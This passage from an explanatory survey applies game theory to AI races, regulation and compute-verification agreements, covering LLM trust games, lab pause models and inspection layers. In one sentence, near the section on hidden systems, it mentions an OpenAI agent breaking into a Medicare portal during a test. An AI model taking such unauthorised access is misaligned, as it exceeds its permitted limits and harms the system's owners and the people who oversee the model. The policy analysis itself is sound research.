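In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game between users, developers and regulators. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large filled all three roles, and the players did not communicate. The prompts described the roles and payoffs. Some games lasted one round and others ten, and in some versions users' trust depended on the regulator's reputation.

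In single-round games without conditional trust, evolutionary theory usually predicted that users would adopt AI while developers and regulators ignored safety. When GPT-4o played the roles, users mostly refused to adopt, and developers were sometimes safe and sometimes not. Conditional trust made GPT-4o more cooperative, even when enforcement was too expensive for the theory to predict cooperation. But it moved Mistral Large towards no adoption, unsafe development and lax regulation, even when enforcement was cheap.

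Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first and then less, while its users showed little trust throughout. GPT-4o's average behaviour was closer to the theory than in single rounds. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and later recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data.

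These departures are weak evidence against the theory because it predicts how a population behaves after much imitation, not how a newcomer plays its first game. The two models also behaved so differently that neither can stand in for real regulators or users. Both date from 2024, and newer models may play differently. Balabanova and colleagues used the same two models in single-round games with commentators. As predicted, the commentators investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough. Regulators mostly didn't enforce, which matched the theory when commentators investigated developers but not when they investigated regulators.

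### Few developers who plan ahead

Bashir and colleagues assume 100 developers that imitate one another, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. In a population that small, chance matters more than payoffs. With β = 0.1 and 100 developers, a change that earns a developer 0.5 more has a 4.9% chance of spreading to all of them, and one that earns it 0.5 less has a 0.03% chance. With five developers, the chances are 22% and 18%. The predicted shares of time are therefore a poor guide to frontier laboratories.

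Developers also plan ahead, but those in *Trust or Check?* are either always safe or always unsafe. Perret and colleagues include a strategy of cooperating until the other player trusts you and then defecting. In Bashir and colleagues' game with F = 0.1, a developer that became unsafe after three rounds would get a payoff of about 2.4 a round from a trusting user, compared with 3.5 for staying safe. Switching would give the higher payoff only if trusting users checked less than about 4% of the time. But a developer that knows which round is the last can gain 0.4 by being unsafe in that round.

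Imitation describes users much better than laboratories, because users are numerous and often rely on other people's experience. A laboratory can respond to the share of users who check, and the 11% threshold holds whether it calculates or imitates. If checks became so burdensome that users stopped making them, a laboratory facing a small penalty would gain by being unsafe, but only until users noticed the harm and left. Its payoff would then fall from 3.5 to 0. Planning may even help, since a laboratory that foresaw this would want to keep the burden of checking low. If its unsafe systems were still worth using, however, users would have no reason to check or leave, and only the penalty would restrain it.

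## Two labs that see each other's progress late

Rival laboratories also oversee each other. Neither can fine or block the other, but each can speed up or slow down its own work in response to what it sees. They often see each other's progress late, because laboratories keep unfinished systems private.

### Races with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team makes a single choice of safety level s, between 0 and 1. A team's capability c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI and then avoids a disaster with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

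The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of s = μ/(2e), or complete safety if μ/(2e) is more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e), so weaker teams give up more safety. If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the teams matters, and the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e. The table shows the chance of a disaster for a few values, calculated with the paper's formulas.

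| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest here when neither team knows either team's capability, because a team then can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only when its rival is also weak. Making capabilities public shifts the danger to close races. As μ grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so at high μ public information is riskier than each team knowing only its own capability. Public information is safer when μ and enmity are both low, because a small lead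 is then enough to make the runner-up stop competing.

Enmity depends partly on how the winner shares its gains. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) have every team pledge to donate part of its profits if it wins. If the pledge covers half the profits, and teams regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, teams with an enmity of 1 behave as if their enmity were 0.625. With μ = 2 and public capabilities, the pledge lowers the chance of a disaster from 42% to 28%.

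In these models the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the outcome uncertain. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 99% of the time at m = 50. The original model is the limit as m grows. Public information turns out to be riskier than private information only when m is high, and in the main illustration the two cross at m = 6. The difference there is tiny even in the limit, where the formulas behind the table put both risks at about 49%. When luck matters more, a close rival has less to gain from cutting safety, and public information is the safer of the two.

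False beliefs about a rival can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and expected it to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for it, but this one shows that such a mistake can last for years.

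### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models laboratories that can respond when a rival slows down, unlike a team that chooses only once. The paper opens with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

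The model has two laboratories. Each advances its technology at a constant speed until it permanently stops. A laboratory's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both laboratories' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster arrives, depends only on the leader's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Once both have stopped, no disaster can occur, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

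If a laboratory continues for a moment after its equally advanced rival stops, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them entirely. The threshold τ^R is the first time the hazard is at least as high as the rate of that gain. Suppose development raises a laboratory's profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. Then τ^R = ln(0.5/0.2)/0.4, or about 2.3 years.

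Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each laboratory sees the other stop immediately, no subgame perfect equilibrium takes the technology past τ^R. The proof works backwards:

1. Suppose one laboratory has stopped and the other is still active at τ^R. The hazard now outweighs the gain from continuing, so the active laboratory stops at once. (This uses an assumption that a less advanced rival never makes further progress more valuable in percentage terms.)
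2. Suppose both are active at τ^R. If one stops, the other sees it and, by step 1, stops too. Either laboratory can therefore bring about a joint stop.
3. Continuing past τ^R would at best be like continuing next to a rival that had stopped there. By step 1, that is worse than stopping. So a laboratory that expected the race to go on would rather end it.

Nash equilibrium alone isn't enough for this result. In one Nash equilibrium, both laboratories race forever. Neither gains by stopping alone, because the other plans to continue even if it sees its rival stop. Subgame perfection rules this out because a laboratory that saw its rival stop would want to stop too.

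In every equilibrium, the leading laboratory goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never advanced. In the example above, a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage gain a laboratory gets from its own progress, so this minimum equals τ^R and both laboratories stop there. In other versions of the model, they may stop at different times, both before τ^R.

The result assumes that existing systems are harmless once development stops. If they remain dangerous, a laboratory weighs its gain from continuing only against the hazard that further development would add. A severe but constant hazard then cannot stop the race, and a higher one can even prolong it, because the laboratories have less of a future to protect.

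### Learning late that a rival has stopped

Now suppose that a lab learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay that averages 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster detection. Unlike the noisy tests discussed earlier, this signal is never wrong. But until it arrives, the lab can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which resembles sequential equilibrium but places weaker restrictions on beliefs after an unexpected event.

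When one laboratory stops first, its rival now keeps advancing until it notices the stop, which cuts into the stopped laboratory's profits and prolongs the hazard. The paper shows how large these effects are with an example in which the discount rate is r = 0.1, the hazard is a constant λ = 1, and a laboratory's profit grows at a rate of a = 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of b = 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard exceeds a from the start, so τ^R is zero and the laboratories should stop immediately.

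Take the unit of time to be a year and measure payoffs in years of current profit. If both stop now, each gets 1/r = 10. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − a + b) = 1.18. A laboratory that stops while its rival never notices gets 1/(r + λ + b) = 0.74. If the rival does eventually notice, stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26 × ω / (ω + 1.35).

The table compares this with the payoff to a laboratory whose rival has already stopped and which races on until it finds out.

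| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

When the average delay is 15 years, stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever. The critical detection rate is therefore 1/15 per year, and in general it is ra/(λ − a + b). If detection is any slower, racing forever is an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both laboratories stop. The critical delay is so long because a hazard of 1 brings a disaster after one year on average, which makes almost anything better than racing. With a hazard of 0.55 and less patient laboratories (r = 0.5), the critical delay falls to about 14 months.

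When detection is faster than the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends the race, but each laboratory would still rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. Fast detection keeps the contest short because it leaves little to gain from stopping second. With an average delay of a month, stopping second is worth only 0.54 more than stopping first, while each extra month in which both race lowers each laboratory's payoff by about 0.6.

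Fudenberg and Koh turn this reasoning into a general bound, under a condition on what happens late in the race. A rival's progress must keep reducing profits by at least some fixed percentage rate, and neither that rate nor the hazard may grow without limit. If detection is then fast enough, every equilibrium ends in finite time, and the expected overshoot beyond τ^R is at most of order 1/ω. For the values above, the bound in years is

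1/ω + 13.6/(ω − 18.3).

The bound applies only when the average delay is below about 20 days. It limits the expected overshoot to at most five months for a delay of one week, and to about two weeks for a delay of one day. The actual overshoot may be much smaller.

### Doubt about the rival

So far each lab has known that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each lab is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call the second type "crazy", though it could also represent a lab that doesn't believe in the danger.

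Rational laboratories can end the race in two ways. One can stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows, or both can stop on an agreed date without waiting to see whether the other has stopped. With an agreed date, each laboratory has a new temptation to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. This keeps it from being left behind by a rival that never stops, and against a rational rival its only loss comes from the detection delay.

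Faster detection therefore makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also undermines an agreed date, because a lab loses less by waiting for confirmation.

When detection is fairly slow, an agreed date requires less trust than stopping first, and there are three zones:

- At low trust, every equilibrium races forever and a disaster is certain.
- At intermediate trust, two equilibria coexist: rational laboratories may stop immediately, or they may race forever because neither wants to go first.
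- At high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, so racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium.

In the high zone, the probability that two rational laboratories race forever is at most (r/a)², where r is the odds of rationality needed for stopping first and a is the actual odds of rationality.

The next table uses the same example and shows how high the probability that a rival is rational must be for each method to work. The last column gives the outcome when that probability is 8.3%, a case the paper works through.

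| Average delay | Needed for an agreed date | Needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% | Stopping now and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first is worthwhile |

Cutting the average delay from three years to one eliminates the early stop, because each laboratory would wait for confirmation. Cutting it to six months restores an early stop in a different form, in which one laboratory stops first and the other follows. This early stop is unreliable near the threshold. With an 8.3% chance of a rational rival and a six-month delay, two rational laboratories could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. If the chance of a rational rival were 50%, that limit would be below 1%.

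These thresholds are very low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With the milder hazard of 0.55 and the less patient labs, the probability that a rival is rational would have to be at least 39%, even if detection were instant. Below such a threshold, the labs race forever in every equilibrium, so instant detection can't make up for too little trust that the rival is rational.

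Trembles do much less damage than this kind of doubt. A laboratory that misses its stopping date by accident stops a moment later, so a rival that went first loses little. A laboratory of the type that never stops leaves its rival exposed until the disaster, and the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the rival is of that type. If the probability of a crazy type shrank to zero, as trembles do under trembling-hand perfection, the laboratories would end up in the zone of high trust whenever detection was faster than the critical rate, and the chance that rational laboratories race forever would vanish too. The prediction changes only when the doubt has a fixed size. (Selten's definition also covers only finite games, whereas a laboratory here can stop at any of infinitely many moments.)

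### Pausing and resuming

In reality, a lab that has stopped can start again. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. That month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* under what conditions profit-seeking labs would do this without government intervention.

Each laboratory now chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1, whatever the laboratories do. The hazard is zero while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold and positive above it, even during a pause. As before, a laboratory's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, and a is larger than b.

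Most of the analysis uses Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each lab's strategy depends only on the current state, here the two labs' capabilities and the safety threshold. Each strategy must be a best response to the other from every state. Past conduct matters only through its effect on the current state, so a lab can't punish its rival for having once broken a promise.

The paper examines two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both labs always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied labs race while they are below the safety threshold, move exactly in step with it once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. A lab that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. If both labs are too far above the threshold, they still race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

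Which profiles are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard:

- Below (1 − v)(a − b), only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − v)(a − b) and (1 − v)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − v)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two labs get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both labs are better off if they both race. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that one lab gets from racing when its rival races anyway. It is higher because a lab that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers the damage from its rival's growth.

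This example uses invented annual values of a = 0.5, b = 0.45, v = 0.5, a discount rate of 0.1 and a constant hazard of 0.1 above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.025 and 0.25, so both profiles are equilibria. Pacing together is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each laboratory, and racing together is worth 6.7. A laboratory that keeps to the threshold while its rival races forever gets 2.5. Both laboratories prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither can bring it about by itself.

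Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. At v = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.1. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the labs can.

Subgame perfect equilibrium lets the laboratories respond to history as well, for instance with a grim trigger, under which they pace until one departs from the agreed path and then race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this supports permanent pacing exactly when both laboratories prefer joint pacing to joint racing. With the profits used here, that is the same lower cutoff as before, so memory doesn't make permanent pacing possible at lower hazards. But the two kinds of strategy treat accidents very differently. Under a grim trigger, one slip starts a permanent race. Under the Markov pacing profile,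 a laboratory that has slipped slightly ahead can wait for its rival, and then both resume pacing. (Capabilities are observed exactly in this version, so no false alarm can set off the trigger.)

### Systems hidden until deployment

In an extension of the model, a lab's rival sees its internal progress only when the lab deploys the system, after a fixed lag L. A lab that has agreed to pace can therefore race in secret for time L. By then it has a lead of (1 − v)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

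The analysis uses Nash equilibrium, which strengthens the negative results because if no Nash equilibrium sustains pacing, no stricter solution concept can. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. When it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained at any lag, since racing isn't worth the danger even in secret. Between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is sustainable only up to a maximum lag, provided that the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff. The table applies their condition to the invented values above.

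| Annual hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.03 | 3.5 months |
| 0.05 | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 46 months |
| 0.30 | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing. In the model, both laboratories have the same estimate of the hazard. If one instead put it at 0.03 while its rival put it at 0.10, the laboratory with the lower estimate would also be tempted to cheat at a much shorter lag.

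Late information makes things worse here, whereas in the static race ignorance of capabilities was the safest condition. The threat of a response keeps each laboratory to the agreed pace, and a rival can't respond to progress it hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that laboratories could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators embedded in the company, as the research organisation METR has tried. An auditor under the White House Accord, who reports only to the company's board, would not help rivals learn of progress sooner.

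The extension assumes that a system poses no danger and earns nothing until it is deployed. The first assumption is doubtful, since the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so during a test. If hidden systems are already dangerous, a lab that races secretly faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But hidden systems can also be profitable, especially if they speed up further research, and that makes cheating more attractive. Which effect is larger would depend on the systems.

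### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people in a race cut corners because they like risk or because of what their rival does. They paired participants online as competing technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both members of a pair chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared the prize if they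 were level. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate measure of their risk attitude did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was a response to the rival. When the race was level and a participant had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely.

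The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had been safe, each step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out each person's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The pattern disappeared among people who had just been unsafe. The researchers also caution that these associations don't establish what caused each choice.

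The rules of the game also explain some of the behaviour. Only winners and those who tied could suffer a setback, so a person who was behind could be unsafe without risking one unless they caught up. A very small lead also won the whole prize, so a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who was safe for all nine. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, one unsafe round carried only a 10% chance of a setback, and was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. In the static models' terms, this is an extremely decisive race, the kind in which close rivals have the most to gain from cutting safety.

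Participants saw their rival's move after every round, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when they learn of it late. Their tendency to match a rival fits the idea that racing and restraint can each be self-sustaining. It also suggests that a lab that wrongly believes its rival is racing might start racing too, as the United States did with its missiles.

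## A compute agreement between states with false alarms

Two states that agree to limit their large training runs have no court to enforce the agreement. Suppose that once a year they receive a public signal of compliance, such as a joint inspectorate's report. If the report contains an alarm, which may be false, either state can punish the other only by resuming its own large training runs, which hurts both.

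### Price wars without cheating

Economists first studied this problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. The firms see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm sold more than its quota or that customers bought less.

*Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) sets out the strategy they proposed. The firms keep output low until the price falls below a trigger, then fight a price war at full output for a fixed number of periods before returning to low output. A lower trigger sets off fewer price wars but makes cheating more tempting. A longer price war makes cheating less tempting but costs the cartel more. If the firms are patient enough, these strategies form an equilibrium, but the firms can't earn full monopoly profits because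 price wars break out even though nobody cheats.

Game theorists call this a repeated game with imperfect public monitoring. The players face the same decision each round, then all see the same imperfect signal of what the others did. The usual solution concept is perfect public equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the public signals so far and form a Nash equilibrium after every possible series of signals.

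In such an equilibrium, the firms know that nobody cheated before any of the price wars. They fight them anyway, because a firm that expects its rivals to produce at full output does best by doing so too. In the audit game, an overseer needed commitment to punish developers it believed innocent, whereas here the firms' expectations of one another are enough. The weakness of this equilibrium is that the firms would all gain from agreeing to skip a price war, and if they expected to skip every one, none would be afraid to cheat. Two governments would be similarly tempted to skip the punishment after an alarm.

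### What a false alarm costs

*Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a partnership game whose payoffs also suit a compute agreement. The story and error rates here are invented. The first state's payoff is listed first.

| | Second state restrains itself | Second state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains itself | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First state cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

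The discount factor δ is 0.9, so a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff today. An alarm sounds with probability α = 0.1 if both states restrain themselves and with probability d = 0.6 if one cheats.

If each state could see all the other's training runs, the threat of racing would keep both restrained, and each would get 2 a period. Now suppose they see only the alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement for good. In an average over time, the current period has a weight of 1 − δ = 0.1 and the future a weight of 0.9. The agreement survives each period with probability 0.9, so its average value v satisfies

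v = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, which gives v = 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05.

A state that cheats once gets 3 now, but the agreement then survives with a probability of only 0.4. Its payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.05 ≈ 0.68, less than the 1.05 it gets by complying, so both states comply. However, the first false alarm comes after ten periods on average, which reduces their payoffs to just over half of what they would get under perfect monitoring.

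In general, this rule deters cheating in the example if

2d − 3α ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the agreement holds only if d is at least 0.206. At d = 0.2 it fails narrowly, since cheating once gives 1.058 and complying gives 1.053. A regulator with a test this weak could try a larger fine, but the states are already using their harshest penalty.

Even when the agreement can hold, racing in every period is also an equilibrium. A state that restrained itself alone would get −1 instead of the 0 it gets by racing, so small trembles don't remove this equilibrium. Trembles of a fixed size affect the agreement's value. If each state accidentally breaks the limit in 1% of periods, perhaps because a company ignored the rules, alarms rise from 10% to about 11% of periods, so the agreement ends a little sooner.

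### Forgiving some alarms

Ending the agreement after every alarm is more punishment than the states need. They could instead hold a public lottery after each alarm and end the agreement only with probability x. Wolitzky finds the best rule of this kind. The calculation, in the notation used here, has three steps.

1. An alarm costs each state L = xv on average.
2. Cheating adds 1 today, with a weight of 1 − δ, and raises the probability of an alarm by d − α. To deter it, the states need δ(d − α)L ≥ 1 − δ.
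3. If nobody cheats, alarms still sound with probability α, so v = 2 − αδL/(1 − δ).

The value is highest when L is just large enough to deter cheating. Substituting that L gives

v = 2 − α/(d − α) = 2 − 1/(d/α − 1) = 1.8.

Each alarm then has about a 12% chance of ending the agreement, which lasts 81 periods on average. Wolitzky shows that no equilibrium in which both states always act alike can do better, however patient they are. More patient states can end the agreement less often, but they also lose more when it ends, and the two effects cancel out.

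A government might find it hard to explain a lottery over a treaty. The states could instead race for a limited time after each alarm, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do. The table compares these responses at d = 0.6.

| Response to an alarm | Deters cheating | Value per period |
|---|---|---|
| Race for 1 period | No | n/a |
| Race for 2 periods | Yes | 1.71 |
| Race for 5 periods | Yes | 1.46 |
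| End the agreement with 12% probability | Yes | 1.80 |
| End the agreement for good | Yes | 1.05 |

Racing for two periods does nearly as well as the lottery. But each period in the model starts afresh, whereas real training runs leave trained models behind. Two years of racing could take both states past the capabilities they had agreed to avoid, so a short lapse probably does more harm than the table suggests.

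The states can also raise the agreement's value by demanding stronger evidence. The ceiling depends only on the ratio d/α. With the bell-curve scores from the audit game, tightening the standard from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 lowers d from 0.6 to 0.21 but raises the ceiling from 1.8 to 1.95. Loosening it to α = 0.3, where d is 0.84, lowers the ceiling to 1.44. In a single audit the strict standard was a poor choice because the overseer had to audit almost everyone. Here the states see the signal every period anyway, and the main loss comes from the punishment. But they can't keep tightening the standard indefinitely. At δ = 0.9, d has to stay above about 0.056 even if there are no false alarms, because an alarm can at most end the agreement.

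Slower reports can also help when monitoring is imperfect. Delay made cooperation harder for the two labs, but their signal was never wrong. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting, which are equivalent when monitoring is perfect. Suppose, for example, that δ is 0.95 and the inspectorate reports on two periods at once. The states risk ending the agreement only if both periods produced an alarm. Two alarms occur 1% of the time if nobody cheats and 6% of the time if one state cheats in one of the periods. The agreement's value rises from 1.8 to about 1.9. The states must not learn the first period's result early, because after a period without an alarm they could cheat in the second without risk.

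### Signals that show who cheated

The ceiling of 1.8 arises because the alarm sounds with the same probability whichever state cheats. The states therefore have to respond to an alarm in a way that hurts both. Compensation wouldn't solve the problem. If the first state had to pay the second after every alarm, the first would have more reason to comply, but the second would gain from cheating and setting off the alarm.

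Suppose that each state has its own alarm, with the same error rates, and that only that state's conduct affects it. A state whose alarm sounds pays the other 1/(d − α) = 2. Cheating gains a state 1 and raises its expected payment by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a payment slightly above 2 deters cheating. False alarms are as common as before, but each state pays and receives an average of 0.2 a period, so the agreement is worth the full 2. The states still need the threat of racing to make each other pay, but both can see whether a payment arrives, so a false alarm cannot trigger that threat. A state that refused to pay would save 2 once and lose 2 in every later period.

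This works even with the weak test, where d is 0.2. The payment rises to 10, but the future of the agreement is worth 18 to each state, so a state that owes the payment will still make it.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a much more general result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can reach almost any possible payoffs that give each player more than it can secure alone. Their theorem mainly requires that violations by different players produce different patterns of signals. Levin adds that the signals must also distinguish among each player's own actions, which requires at least as many possible signals as actions, and he calls this "quite a strong requirement".

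The theorem holds without payments, since the accused state could instead accept a lower limit on its training runs for a while, and the other state a higher one. If the states are very patient, small adjustments like this are enough, and the loss from false alarms shrinks towards zero. At a discount factor of 0.9, some loss would remain. Patient states could also sustain very bad outcomes in the same way, so the theorem shows that a good agreement is possible, but not that states will reach one.

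An alarm from a sensor inside a known data centre identifies the state responsible. But if inspectors find a large training run on chips that a shell company rented in a third country, the alarm may be correct without showing which state is behind the company. If it could be either, the states can again use only punishments that hurt both.

### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could sustain a pause in frontier AI development. He has in mind proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

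Gan's model covers a single round of decisions at a review date during the pause, when one country is six months ahead of the other. The countries choose how intensively to monitor each other, and then each decides whether to keep to the pause or secretly advance. In his main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2, a contested race is worth 1, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If the monitors find a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.

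The chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the monthly rate of findings and w is the response window, the number of months before the advance becomes decisive. Deterrence requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 from restraint, so neither will choose m above 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

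At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Deterrence then requires a 32% chance of finding a secret advance in time. That makes cheating unattractive, but a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Both countries' installed computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, after which monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

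| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months, not every 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

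All the payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, so the dates show only which changes matter most. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If a race carries the 80% risk of catastrophe in Gan's underlying scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. In this case, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

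Gan acknowledges that his model omits false findings and says they could make agreement harder. A rough extension of his example suggests how much harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false finding starts the contested race, whether or not anyone cheats. The gain from restraint falls from 1.5 to 1.35, so the countries are willing to pay a tenth less for monitoring. The gain from cheating falls in the same proportion, so deterrence needs as much monitoring as before. The critical window rises to about 7.7 months, and the agreement can hold until about month 16 instead of month 18.9. If that chance were above 43%, the agreement couldn't start.

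The extension assumes that the countries act on every finding. A country that was certain of its rival's compliance would dismiss every finding against it, as the overseer dismissed bad safety reports in Bagwell's theorem, and monitoring would deter nobody. Repeated interaction helps because each country may expect its rival to start racing after an alarm, whatever the rival privately believes.

### Six layers of verification

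How low α and how high d could be depends on the inspection methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing is what a state says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper doesn't estimate error rates, so the table's entries are inferences from the strengths and weaknesses it describes.

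| Layer | Detection rate d | False-alarm rate α |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Potentially the highest, but low if a supplier has tampered with the chips | Potentially the lowest, because the chips record their own activity |
| Taps on the network between chips | High if states can vet the taps and protect them | Low if software can reliably match the traffic to the declared work |
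| Sensors such as power meters | Moderate, since they show computing that the declared work doesn't account for | Higher, since inspectors must estimate how much power honest work would use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Higher when more people know of the violation, lower when they are loyal | Depends on how many reports are mistaken or malicious |
| Interviews with staff | Depends on how well accomplices lie | Higher if inspectors treat every inconsistency as suspicious |
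| National intelligence | Uncertain, but it doesn't need the other state's consent | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a state's refusal of an inspection as a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would raise d, since a cheating state couldn't avoid being caught by refusing, but it would add false alarms whenever a state refused for another reason.

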